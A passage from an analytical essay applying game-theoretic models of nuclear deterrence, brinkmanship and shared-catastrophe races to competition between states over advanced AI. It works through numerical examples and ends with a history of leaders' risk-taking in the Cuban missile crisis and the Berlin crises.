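| What happens | The challenger stays out | The defender yields and the challenger gains 10 |

With no nuclear risk, the defender would fight if challenged. The challenger knows this and expects to lose by fighting, so it stays out. When the nuclear hazard is 0.01, the defender's expected loss from a nuclear exchange is 9.5, nearly twice what it can expect to win, so it yields and the challenger takes the prize.

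This can happen even if the challenger isn't reckless. If it would lose 200 in a nuclear war, as the defender would, its payoff from fighting is −10.5, so it has more reason than before to avoid war. If it doesn't mind nuclear war, its payoff is −0.95, almost the same as with no nuclear risk. Deterrence fails in both cases because the added risk makes the defender unwilling to fight.

This defender stops being willing to fight once the chance that the war turns nuclear exceeds 1.2 per cent. To restore deterrence at a hazard of 0.01, it would have to arm until its chance of winning a conventional war was 80 per cent, compared with 42 per cent if there were no nuclear risk. In this case, a government that hoped nuclear risk would save it the cost of an army would need a much larger army than it would without that risk.

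### When more risk helps

Added risk helps the defender if one number in the example changes. Suppose the challenger loses only 0.8 per unit of time by fighting. With no nuclear risk, it expects to gain 1 by fighting, so it challenges and war follows. Now suppose each side would lose 200 in a nuclear war, and the defender introduces a nuclear hazard of 0.002. The challenger's payoff from fighting falls to −1.0, while the defender's is still positive at +0.5. Because the defender would still fight and the challenger would not, the defender keeps the prize without a war.

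This works only if the risk falls within a certain range. The challenger stays out only if the chance that a war turns nuclear is at least 0.5 per cent, and the defender is willing to fight only if that chance is no more than 1.2 per cent. Dixit and colleagues described the same difficulty in brinkmanship generally, where the risk must be high enough to make the target comply but low enough for the coercer to tolerate.

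A challenger who is less afraid of disaster narrows this range and can eliminate it. If the challenger would lose only 20 in a nuclear war, the risk needed to deter it rises to 4.8 per cent, but the defender still gives up at 1.2 per cent. No amount of shared risk works against this challenger, because the defender would yield before the risk was large enough to deter it. With these numbers, the range disappears once the challenger's loss from nuclear war is less than two-fifths of the defender's.

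The defender could instead arm until it had a 62.5 per cent chance of winning a conventional war. That would deter the challenger without any nuclear risk, even if the challenger didn't care about nuclear war, because its smaller chance of victory would no longer justify the losses from conventional fighting. Against a risk-acceptant leader, a coercer may do better by reducing the leader's chance of success than by making failure worse.

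Schram expects added risk to strengthen deterrence mainly when both sides value the prize highly. The defender is then already willing to fight, and deterrence depends on making war bad enough for the challenger. For example, he thinks the West would have needed a larger army to protect West Germany if nobody had invented nuclear weapons. When both sides value the prize only moderately, the defender's willingness to fight is usually in doubt, and added risk increases that doubt. Schram suggests that American leaders might not have been willing to fight in Vietnam if the war had carried a greater risk of a strategic nuclear exchange. Using tactical nuclear weapons there would have raised that risk, and could have required more conventional forces to keep the United States in the war.

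He uses the same reasoning to criticise President Eisenhower's strategy of relying on nuclear threats while keeping conventional forces small. Eisenhower's successor, Kennedy, expanded those forces to give himself more choices. In the model, more choices let a defender deter in more situations, though deterrence still fails against a challenger who values the prize highly enough.

Schram also found that raising the nuclear hazard always makes war less likely. Part of that reduction comes from defenders who no longer dare to fight, so judging a threat by whether it kept the peace could be misleading. In the worked example, there is no war at either level of risk, but the defender loses the prize at the higher level.

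Schram examined a variation in which the defender can set the nuclear hazard without giving anything up, and found that such a defender can deter in more situations. It raises the hazard when the challenger needs to be frightened and lowers it when the challenger doubts that it would fight. A government facing a stubborn rival might therefore strengthen its threat by making a conflict safer to enter.

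When the challenger is unsure how much the defender cares, the defender can also show its resolve by arming more heavily than it needs to. A less resolute defender would not pay for so large a force, so the challenger believes the signal and stays out. Schram contrasts this with showing resolve by raising nuclear risk, as in Powell's work. A defender that raises the risk loses nothing unless war breaks out, so a less resolute one can easily do the same. Raising the risk is therefore informative only if some defenders actually go to war.

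These results apply to disputes over something important to both sides but not essential to their survival. Neither side in the model would deliberately start a nuclear war to stop the other from taking the prize. Only the defender can arm, and Schram notes that letting the challenger arm too would sometimes undermine the results. A government that thought a rival's superintelligence would destroy it might keep fighting at levels of risk that would make Schram's defender yield. But it might need allies, who could back down first.

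### Quick and decisive action

Since the nuclear danger in Schram's model lasts only as long as the war, both sides are safer if the war is short. Wars are short when one side is much stronger. With the numbers from the worked example and a nuclear hazard of 0.01, the effect is considerable:

| Defender's chance of winning a conventional war | Average length | Chance that the war turns nuclear |
|---|---|---|
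| 50% | 4.8 | 4.8% |
| 80% (or 20%) | 3.1 | 3.1% |
| 90% (or 10%) | 1.8 | 1.8% |
| 95% (or 5%) | 0.9 | 0.9% |

A defender that expects to fight can therefore reduce the nuclear danger either by committing more force or by committing much less and accepting that it will probably lose quickly. Schram found that a higher nuclear hazard pushes strongly armed defenders to arm more and weakly armed ones to arm less. When the two sides are about equal, other effects can outweigh this one.

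His main historical example is the Soviet response to the Hungarian Revolution. In October 1956, revolutionaries in Budapest overthrew the communist leadership, and Imre Nagy became prime minister. Soviet leaders considered negotiating with him but changed their minds within days. In early November, 30,000 Soviet troops invaded and surrounded Budapest, and they crushed the revolution in a little over a week.

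The invasion could have brought in the United States. The Eisenhower administration had publicly called for "rolling back" Soviet influence in Eastern Europe, and Soviet leaders recognised that the crisis might lead to a confrontation with the West. Schram argues that the nuclear danger, rather than making them cautious, could have encouraged them to use more force so that the fighting would be over before the West could join in. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later told his son that the Americans had perhaps stayed out because everything happened too quickly for them to act.

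Khrushchev's remark is about why the Americans stayed out, so it is only indirect evidence of why the Soviet Union moved so fast. A government has many reasons to end a revolution quickly, as Schram acknowledges, and Soviet leaders also feared that this one would spread, so they might have done the same without any nuclear danger. The prospect of a wider war did not restrain them in Hungary, but the case doesn't show that it made them more forceful.

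Schram offers a second example from 2019, when India abolished the special status of Jammu and Kashmir, part of a region that Pakistan also claims. India sent at least 40,000 additional soldiers and police there and cut off telephone and internet services. Faced with demands in parliament for a response, Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan, asked whether he was supposed to go to war. The size of the deployment left Pakistan with few useful options. But Schram had no record of Indian leaders' discussions, so it is again unclear whether nuclear danger influenced their decision.

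### Whether danger would speed up a dash for AI

Schram wrote about conventional wars, so applying this result to an AI project is an inference. The reasoning seems to carry over if a government faces a risk of war for as long as its project continues. It could then escape the danger by stopping or by finishing sooner, and a coercer who raised the monthly risk would make both more attractive.

Suppose a leader can choose between a careful project that takes two years and has a 10 per cent chance of loss of control at the end, and a rushed one that takes one year and has a 25 per cent chance. Suppose also that finishing safely guarantees victory, and that war and loss of control are equally disastrous. The table gives each project's total chance of disaster under two levels of war risk.

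| | War risk of 1% a month | War risk of 3% a month |
|---|---|---|
| Careful project | 29% | 57% |
| Rushed project | 34% | 48% |

The careful project is safer when the war risk is 1 per cent a month, but the rushed project is safer when the coercer raises that risk to 3 per cent. The higher risk would make a leader whose resolve is 40 per cent give up, but one whose resolve is 60 per cent would switch to the rushed project. Among cases in which war doesn't come first, the chance that his project ends in loss of control would then rise from 8 to 17 per cent.

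In this example, the threat stops the more cautious leader but makes the more reckless one cut corners. The extra risk of losing control would fall on everyone, including the coercer. Models of AI races usually leave out this kind of threat and include only the effect of competition on how careful builders are.

The example depends on the risk of war building up over time. A coercer could instead try to tie the risk to reckless behaviour, raising it when the builder skips safety tests or suddenly expands its project and lowering it when the builder slows down. Rushing would then increase the risk instead of reducing it. But the coercer would need to see inside the project, and the builder would have to believe that slowing down made it safer. There are also physical limits to how much a project can speed up. A government that can't get more chips or electricity might be unable to finish sooner,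 however frightened it was.

### More force or less risk

Powell had reached a different conclusion about nuclear danger in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*. He assumed that using more military power makes a side more likely to get what it wants but also makes the conflict more likely to get out of control. A challenger must therefore trade power against risk, and it uses less power when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side.

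Powell found that if each addition of force brings a larger increase in risk, intense conflict becomes less likely and lower-level conflict becomes more likely. Scholars call this the stability–instability paradox because the danger that discourages a major war can make a small one seem safer. The Kargil War, which India and Pakistan fought with some restraint in 1999, fits his account.

Powell expects nuclear danger to make states hold back, while Schram expects it sometimes to make them strike harder. They disagree because they make different assumptions about the source of the risk: in Powell's model, adding conventional forces always increases the risk of escalation, while in Schram's it can reduce the risk by shortening the war. Each assumption is plausible for some conflicts, and Schram says later models should consider risks from both the size of the first clash and the time spent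 fighting.

*Threading the Needle* advises a coercer to limit an operation's area, targets, forces and duration, because a long operation gives more opportunities for mistakes and for emotions to take hold, and a large one can look like an attempt to overthrow the target state's government. The operation must still succeed, or the target state can hold out. The coercer also needs nuclear forces that would survive a first strike, so that the target state cannot credibly threaten to use nuclear weapons to reverse a limited defeat.

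Few operations are likely to meet all these conditions, and the target can make them harder to meet by adopting plans to use nuclear weapons early in a conventional war, which makes even a small attack riskier. A leader who is willing to accept more danger than his opponent has an obvious reason to do this.

### When the more resolute side takes fewer risks

In a pure contest of nerves, a coercer can judge how much danger its opponent will accept by how dangerously the opponent behaves. This does not always work when the actions have drawbacks besides the risk they create. In an example from Kenkel and Schram, the more resolute side can end up taking the smaller risk.

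The defender has the same choice as in the contest of nerves, between a mild response (a 5 per cent risk of war for 40 per cent of the prize) and a strong one (a 20 per cent risk for 75 per cent). One kind of defender is more resolute because it would lose only 0.1 in a war, on a scale where the whole prize is worth 1. The less resolute kind would lose 0.3.

The two kinds of defender also pay different amounts to carry out each response, whether or not war follows:

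| | Cost of mild response | Cost of strong response | Payoff from mild | Payoff from strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More resolute defender | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.275 | 0.18 |
| Less resolute defender | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.085 | 0.04 |

The more resolute defender chooses the mild response because it loses so little by carrying it out. The less resolute defender would lose nearly as much from the mild response as from the strong one, so it chooses the strong one and runs four times the risk of war.

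In Kenkel and Schram's analysis, this reversal depends on two quantities. The first is how much more the strong response adds to the resolute defender's costs than to the less resolute defender's. The second is how much risk the strong response adds, weighted by the difference in what war would cost the two defenders. If the first is larger, the less resolute defender takes the greater risk. If the second is larger, the usual pattern returns. In the example, making war ten times as costly for both kinds of defender removes the reversal, and both choose the mild response. The reversal is therefore more likely in conflicts where escalation would be bad but bearable than in ones where it would mean nuclear destruction.

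They also point out that states sometimes adopt risky policies for their practical effect rather than to frighten an adversary. Western governments have armed Ukraine despite the risk of a wider war because they want to help it fight, not because they expect fear of that war to make Russia withdraw. A rival may likewise take a dangerous step over AI for its practical effect, or because it has no better way to get what it wants. Raising the danger further to test its resolve would then put both sides at more risk without giving the rival a better option.

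## Models of an AI race in which everyone shares the catastrophe

A government that gives up its AI project can still suffer if a rival keeps building and loses control, so fear of that disaster may give a leader little reason to stop.

Governments faced a similar problem in 1942, when physicists on the American and German atomic bomb projects worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) recounts that Arthur Compton, a leader of the American project, first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to run any chance of ending humanity. He later settled on a limit of about three in a million. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that Hitler did not like the thought of the earth under his rule becoming a glowing star. Memoirs published in 1970 are weak evidence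 of what Hitler thought, but by Speer's account even he disliked the danger his own weapon might pose.

### Why the size of the disaster drops out

In *The Suicide Region*, the finance scholar David Tan (2025) modelled the AI race as a preemption game, in which players choose when to act and the first to act takes the prize. Two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. Tan revised the work in May 2026 as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

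In the revised version, a safe AGI is worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. The leader pays *I* to develop it. With probability *q* the AGI is unsafe, and each state then loses *D*. The payoffs are

Leader: (1 − S)(1 − q)V − qD − I

Follower: S(1 − q)V − qD

The expected loss from disaster, *qD*, is the same in both lines. When a state compares leading with following, the two losses cancel, and it prefers to lead whenever

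V > I / [(1 − 2S)(1 − q)]

The cost of the disaster does not appear in this condition. It does appear when the state asks whether deployment is worthwhile in itself. The leader's own payoff is positive only if

V > (I + qD) / [(1 − S)(1 − q)]

Tan's "suicide region" lies between the two thresholds. There, a state deploys because leading is better than following, even though it expects to lose by deploying.

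Suppose the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), the investment costs 10, the chance of disaster is 20 per cent and a safe AGI is worth 30.

| Loss from disaster | Payoff from leading | Payoff from following | Advantage of leading | Suicide region (values of AGI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +14 | 0 | 14 | None |
| 100 | −6 | −20 | 14 | 12.5 to 37.5 |
| 1,000 | −186 | −200 | 14 | 12.5 to 262.5 |

The last column illustrates that the suicide region widens as the disaster gets worse, a claim that was not among the first draft's stated contributions. In every row, a state deploys once AGI is worth more than 12.5, so a worse disaster doesn't cause more deployment. The region widens because the state expects to lose from more of its decisions to deploy.

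Tan contrasts this with a nuclear stand-off in which both sides can retaliate. A state that holds back there survives, so its payoff from waiting is 0. If *q* is now the chance that a first strike fails to disarm the enemy, striking is worthwhile only when the prize exceeds (I + qD)/(1 − q). With a loss of 1,000, the prize must be worth more than 262.5, compared with 12.5 in the AI race. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes the suicide region in plain language as a situation in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid that the other will get it first.

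The *probability* of disaster does not cancel out as its size does, because a leader who will probably lose control will probably not enjoy the prize either. In the example, the value of the prize at which a state deploys rises from 12.5 to 25 if the chance of disaster is 60 per cent, and to 100 if it is 90 per cent. This weakens Tan's prediction that a "warning shot" (a limited AI disaster) would not slow the race. He reasons that it would only make leaders raise their estimate of *D*, but it could also persuade them that AI is harder to control than they thought, which would make them wait. The effect would be small if the prize were enormous. A state that expected AGI to be worth 10,000 would deploy until the chance of disaster reached 99.9 per cent.

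### When the disaster counts again

The loss from disaster cancels only if a state faces the same chance of it, and would suffer equally from it, whether it leads or follows. Suppose the chance of disaster is *q*₁ if the state deploys first and *q*₂ if it lets its rival do so. In a winner-takes-all race, the advantage of leading is then

(1 − q₁)V − I − (q₁ − q₂)D

The size of the disaster now matters in proportion to the difference that the state's own choice makes to the risk.

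Delay can create such a difference. Tan assumes that longer safety research makes AGI safer, but he compares leader and follower at the same deployment date, so a state gains no extra research by letting its rival go first. Suppose instead that the rival is a year behind and would use that year to reduce the risk from 20 to 15 per cent. With the earlier numbers, the advantage of leading is 14 − 0.05*D*. If the loss from disaster, *D*, is greater than 280, the state would prefer its rival to win a year later.

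The same reasoning can speed up the race if the state thinks its rival is more careless. If it puts the risk from a rival's AGI at 25 per cent, the advantage of leading becomes 14 + 0.05*D*, so the more its leader fears disaster, the more reason he has to hurry. Once *D* exceeds 200, he would deploy even an AGI with no economic value, just to keep the rival from deploying first. Tan calls this extra incentive the saviour premium. He finds it in statements by the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI, who have each justified competing by claiming to be a better steward than their rivals, though a company head who only wanted to win would have reason to make the same claim.

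*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments, sometimes for longer than would be best for the industry as a whole. A state, however, can learn from a rival's failure only if it survives that failure. The paper also finds that a race to the bottom is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar.

Alternatively, the leader may suffer more from the disaster than the follower. With a 20 per cent risk, the advantage of leading disappears if the leader would lose 70 more than the follower. Tan proposes creating this difference artificially by having a developer deposit money before deploying AGI and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate. The penalty would have to be 2*D* to make the developer wait until deployment benefited both players together, because each of them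 stands to lose *D*. Tan concedes that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, and thinks the scheme would work best for disasters that people survive. Applying it to governments would be harder still, since no authority could collect the money from the United States or China. A threat of war is a cruder penalty of the same type. It does not cancel out, because the target can avoid it by not building.

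The result also changes if the loser gets a share of the gains. If the follower were sure of half the value of a safe AGI, going first would bring no advantage. If a disaster meant a loss of 100, a share of 40 per cent would be enough to make the leader wait until deployment benefited the two states together. Tan suggests a treaty to share the gains, but a winner powerful enough to dominate every other country could refuse to honour it. Tan's model also assumes that the follower gets no less than zero if the leader's AGI is safe. A government that expects a victorious rival to destroy it would put its payoff from losing far below zero, and would have more reason to race.

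Tan's comparison also assumes that somebody will deploy. In the middle row of the table, leading is worth −6 and following −20, but both states would get 0 if neither deployed. So a state that was sure its rival wouldn't deploy would hold back too. This is true throughout the suicide region, because leading there brings an expected loss. A worse disaster widens the range of cases in which states that distrust each other will race, but in those same cases they would keep an agreement if they could trust it.

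He answers that the race is already under way, so each state must assume that the other will keep accelerating. The model can't show whether leaders do assume this. He accepts that reliable monitoring could calm the race while both sides were far from success. Near the end, though, a state that learned its rival was about to win might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

### The most reckless competitor

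Tan's two states are identical, so his model cannot represent a leader who is more willing than others to risk catastrophe. Polborn's model allows for such a leader. Each competitor chooses how tightly to restrain its technology. Looser restraint makes the technology more powerful, but past some unknown point it causes a catastrophe that destroys everyone. The chance of catastrophe depends only on the loosest restraint that any competitor chooses.

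A competitor that is more careful than the least careful one reduces its chance of winning without making anyone safer. Polborn shows that all competitors therefore end up with the same level of restraint, and that the most reckless one alone determines which levels are stable. The risk also depends on how decisive a small lead is. For a race between two competitors, the table uses his formula to give the chance of catastrophe in the safest stable outcome, both when a 10 per cent stronger technology makes a competitor a slight favourite and when it makes victory almost certain.

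| How much the competitors value winning | Odds of 1.3 to 1 for the stronger side | Odds of 17 to 1 for the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| Both: a tenth as good as catastrophe is bad | 7% | 42% |
| One of them: as good as catastrophe is bad | 33% | 83% |

If a small lead is nearly decisive, even two competitors who fear catastrophe far more than they want to win will accept a 42 per cent chance of catastrophe. When a small lead matters less, one reckless leader can raise the risk for both sides from 7 to 33 per cent. These figures describe the best cases, because total recklessness on both sides is also always a stable outcome.

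The careful side has so little influence because its restraint does not reduce the risk while the other side is less careful. If each project carried a separate danger, one state's caution would reduce the total risk even if its rival did not respond.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between firms rather than states. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes doom less likely when AGI arrives. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size, but in larger markets they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

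Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so the firm may as well join and hope to win (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026). This is close to Tan's reasoning, although here the firms also choose how much to spend on safety.

In this model, dividing the industry's resources among more firms makes the race more dangerous because the firms put a larger share of those resources into speed. Polborn's earlier model gave the opposite result, and two was usually the most dangerous number of competitors. In that model, restraint uses no resources, and a little extra recklessness is less likely to decide who wins when there are more rivals. A race between only the United States and China could therefore look relatively safe if the later model fits it better, or especially dangerous if the earlier one does.

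Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that a firm can benefit from credibly committing to caution, because its rivals then slow down too. Giving firms more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can make AGI safer when there are few firms. A government could use these results to decide whether to merge, fund or restrict its own companies. The results are harder to apply to rival governments, which have no regulator above them.

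### The case for restraint

Several other analyses conclude that fear of losing control should help states cooperate. They differ from Tan's mainly in letting each state choose to hold back before it has concluded that its rival will race.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries choose between normal and accelerated development, and both suffer a fixed cost if either accelerates. If coming first is worth 100 and coming second 20, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 70 per cent, then accelerating alone gains it 16 on average before the shared cost is subtracted. With a shared cost of 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, because each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. With a shared cost of 30, each prefers not to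 accelerate as long as the other doesn't.

In both cases, however, accelerating is still the best reply to a rival that accelerates. The rival has already exposed both countries to the shared harm, and a careful country would only reduce its own chance of coming first. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress ways for each government to check what the other is doing. They also examine a version in which the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Countries tempted to accelerate can cooperate more easily while AGI still seems unlikely to arrive in any given round, because the returns from ordinary AI progress then matter more.

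Katzke and Futerman start from the beliefs of people who want the United States to race. If superintelligence would let one state overpower all the others, a state that lost control of it would be in mortal danger too. To gain such an advantage, a state would have to progress extremely fast, or rivals would keep up, and that would leave little time to develop methods of control. Even a successful project could end American democracy, because the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones.

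Katzke and Futerman call the result a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. Each state therefore prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do so, and to race if it doesn't. The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on states preferring mutual restraint to winning the race alone. Katzke and Futerman defend this by assuming that states mainly want to survive and don't set out to expand. That assumption may not hold for a leader who wants to dominate the world.

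A state that only wants to survive may still build superintelligence if it distrusts its rival. In another of their examples, the United States expects a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, it expects a 20 per cent chance that China will build it and either lose control or dominate the United States. The United States considers loss of control and Chinese domination equally bad, so it chooses the lower risk and builds.

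*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly 2026) also argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. The sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Reliable audits would give each country the confidence to hold back in a trust dilemma, but they would do less to restrain a leader who preferred to race even after confirming that his rival had stopped.

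*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay on the online forum LessWrong, works out how dangerous AI must be before mutual restraint becomes stable. It answers two advocates of racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any agreement would be unstable because states could break out of it too easily. Hunter Ash pointed out that a state can keep nuclear weapons in reserve to retaliate, but cannot retaliate with an AI it has chosen not to build.

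In the essay's model, a state that is sure of its rival's restraint will also hold back if the chance of catastrophe is above

W / (W + D)

where *W* is the gain from winning and *D* the loss from catastrophe. This is Powell's formula for resolve when giving way costs nothing. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. The essay notes that the pain of losing does not affect this threshold, since nobody loses if neither side builds. But it matters a great deal to a leader who isn't sure what his rival will do.

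### A race game with numbers

Suppose two states must each decide whether to build superintelligence. If neither builds, nothing changes and each gets 0. A leader gains 10 by winning and loses 90 in a catastrophe. If both build, each has an equal chance of finishing first. Suppose also, for now, that the chance of catastrophe is the same whether one state builds or both do.

A cautious leader loses 10 if the rival wins. A fearful leader ranks defeat level with extinction, so he loses 90. When the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent, their average payoffs are:

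| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious leader holds back | 0 | −26 |
| Cautious leader builds | −10 | −18 |
| Fearful leader holds back | 0 | −90 |
| Fearful leader builds | −10 | −50 |

For example, a leader who builds alone has an 80 per cent chance of gaining 10 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 90, for an average of −10. A leader who is sure that the rival will hold back should hold back too.

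If building alone carries a chance *q* of catastrophe, it is worth 10 − 100*q*. A leader whose rival shows restraint therefore does best by racing only while *q* is below 10 per cent, and this threshold is the same for both leaders.

If the rival keeps building, neither leader should stop unless catastrophe is certain, because stopping would not reduce the risk. This changes if competition makes both projects more dangerous. Suppose two projects carry twice the risk of one. The cautious leader then stops if the risk from a single project would exceed 10 per cent, or 20 per cent for the two together. The fearful leader keeps going until the two projects make catastrophe certain, because he prefers any chance of winning to certain defeat.

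Leaders will usually be unsure whether their rival has stopped. If the rival builds with probability *p*, and the chance of catastrophe again doesn't depend on how many states build, racing stops being the best reply when the chance of catastrophe reaches

Cautious leader: 10 / (100 − 90p)

Fearful leader: (10 + 40p) / (100 − 50p)

| Chance that the rival builds | Cautious leader stops at | Fearful leader stops at |
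|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 12% | 20% |
| 50% | 18% | 40% |
| 90% | 53% | 84% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

If both leaders see a 20 per cent chance that the rival is building secretly and a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, the cautious one holds back and the fearful one races. The fearful leader races because he distrusts his rival, so inspections that removed all his suspicion would make him as restrained as the cautious leader.

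Inspections would do much less to restrain an ambitious leader, who wants the prize itself. If he gains 90 from winning and loses 90 in a catastrophe, he will build even when his rival holds back, as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 50 per cent. Below that level he has no trust dilemma, and he would break an agreement even if he knew his rival was keeping it.

### Adding a threat of war

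A coercer can add a risk of war that the leader faces only if he builds. Suppose the chance of catastrophe from AI is 5 per cent, low enough that all three leaders would build without a threat. Assume also that war would be as bad as extinction and would come before anyone finished building. The ambitious leader, like the cautious one, is assumed to lose 10 if defeated. The table shows how high the risk of war must be to stop each leader from building.

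| | Coercer does not build | Coercer builds too |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious leader | 5% | 11% |
| Fearful leader | 5% | 100% |
| Ambitious leader | 47% | 38% |

The fearful leader is as easy to deter as the cautious one if he believes that giving way will leave him safe. But if the coercer is also racing, giving way means certain defeat for the fearful leader, and nothing short of certain war will stop him. A coercer that wants to frighten him into stopping must therefore stop racing too and convince him that it has.

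The pattern is reversed for the ambitious leader. Competition from the coercer reduces his chance of winning to a half, so a somewhat smaller risk of war, 38 per cent, is enough to stop him. But that is still a huge risk, and the coercer would run it too. A coercer with the cautious leader's values would lose 14 on average if it let its rival build alone, so it would accept at most a 16 per cent chance of war to prevent that. It could credibly threaten enough risk to stop the cautious leader, or the fearful one if the coercer had given up its own project, but not the ambitious one.

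## What nuclear crises show about leaders who accept risk

In models, every leader has a limit to the risk he will run, but real leaders don't announce their limits and may not know them. The nearest thing to a test of those limits is the record of confrontations between nuclear powers, in which leaders had to choose between giving way and risking disaster.

### Three leaders facing one danger

In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. John F. Kennedy, Nikita Khrushchev and Fidel Castro all had to consider that an American attack on the island might escalate to nuclear war.

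Kennedy deliberately raised the risk of war during the Cuban missile crisis. *Threading the Needle* recounts that he first leaned towards bombing the missile sites, then settled on a naval blockade backed by preparations for an air strike and an invasion. He made these preparations even though he expected an attack on Cuba to provoke a Soviet seizure of Berlin, which would have left him no military answer except nuclear weapons. But he was more willing to compromise than he appeared. On 27 October, Khrushchev publicly demanded that American missiles leave Turkey in exchange for the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba, and Kennedy was willing to agree in public if nothing else worked. That evening his brother Robert offered the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, a pledge not to invade Cuba and a private assurance about the missiles in Turkey. Robert also told him that American generals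 were eager to fight.

Khrushchev started the crisis by sending the missiles, but he became more careful once the Americans found them. On the night of 22 October, the Presidium, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, discussed using short-range battlefield nuclear weapons if the Americans landed in Cuba. Notes of the meeting, in the Cold War International History Project's *Session of 22 23 Oct 1962* (2022), record the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, urging his colleagues to wait to avoid giving the Americans grounds for using atomic weapons. Another passage, in the National Security Archive's *Protocol No 60*, has Soviet forces in Cuba preparing for combat but not using atomic weapons at first. When an official suggested answering an American attack by challenging Berlin, Khrushchev told him to keep such advice to himself.

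In *Fidel Castro's Letter* of 26 October, Castro told Khrushchev that he expected an American attack within one to three days, more likely an air strike than an invasion. But if the Americans invaded to occupy Cuba, he wrote, the Soviet Union must never let them strike first with nuclear weapons, and the invasion would be the moment to eliminate that danger forever. Khrushchev took this as a proposal to start a nuclear war, while the archivists who summarised Castro's *Telegram from Fidel Castro to N. S. Khrushchev* (1962) took it as a suggestion of retaliation. Each reading is partly right, because the strike would have answered an invasion, but the Soviet Union would have been the first to attack the other's homeland with nuclear weapons.

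For Castro, losing the revolution seems to have been about as bad as nuclear war, which gives him a resolve close to 100 per cent in Powell's formula. But Khrushchev commanded the missiles and could remove them without Castro's consent, so he was the one the United States had to frighten. The crisis therefore shows how a threat worked on a leader who feared disaster, but not what would have happened if Castro had been in charge of the weapons.

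### What moved Khrushchev

Khrushchev's willingness to settle rose and fell with his fear of an American attack. On 26 October, Soviet intelligence indicated that an invasion was imminent, and he offered to withdraw the missiles in return for a pledge not to invade Cuba. When no attack had come a day later, he grew calmer and added the demand that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Then he heard that Kennedy was about to give a speech. Soviet leaders thought it might announce military operations, and he hurried to accept the American terms. *Threading the Needle* points out that he had probably learned on 25 October that American nuclear forces were on their highest alert short of war. His later changes of mind followed news about a conventional attack rather than the nuclear alert.

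It is less clear how much the American offer mattered. One of Khrushchev's aides remembered that Dobrynin's report of his meeting with Robert Kennedy made the Presidium more nervous. But the notes in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol* (1962) list the agreement to dismantle the missiles before that report. Khrushchev may therefore have decided to withdraw his missiles before he knew that the United States would remove its own from Turkey.

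A conventional attack would have been frightening for two reasons that are hard to separate. First, Soviet forces would have lost. Nikolai Beloborodov, a Soviet general in Cuba, recalled that the balance of conventional forces was ten to one against them and that only tactical nuclear weapons could have repelled a massive assault. Second, Khrushchev thought an attack would lead to nuclear war. He told the Czechoslovak leader, Antonín Novotný, so two days after the settlement, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Minutes of Conversation between the Delegations of the CPCz and the CPSU* (1962).

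Historians give different reasons for Khrushchev's retreat in the Cuban missile crisis. The Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink* describes him backing down when he realised that he could not win. Blanton, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn't What It Used to Be*, writes that both leaders stepped back because they sensed that events were spinning out of control. The two accounts are compatible, because Khrushchev was so weak around Cuba that every way of keeping the missiles was dangerous. Shared risk helped persuade him to withdraw them, but so did the prospect of an ordinary military defeat, and he could present the American pledge not to invade Cuba as a success at home.

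Khrushchev's conduct over Berlin is clearer evidence that a growing sense of danger can stop a leader who has been pressing hard. Soviet conventional forces were much stronger than Western forces around the city, and from 1958 he demanded that Western troops leave it. In April 1961, he told the American columnist Walter Lippmann that no Western statesman was stupid enough to start a war over Berlin. Kennedy declared in July that the United States would not abandon the city, and nine days later Khrushchev told allied leaders that the Americans might go to war after all. He dropped the ultimatum and settled for building the Berlin Wall. He had pressed on partly because he did not believe in the danger, so the case is weak evidence of how a leader who believes in the danger and accepts it would act.

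Much of the danger in the Cuban missile crisis put no pressure on leaders to settle, because they did not know about it. An American spy plane strayed over Siberia, and the fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear missiles. A test tape made a radar station in New Jersey appear to detect a Soviet attack. The crew of a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships.

### An ally who was ready for disaster

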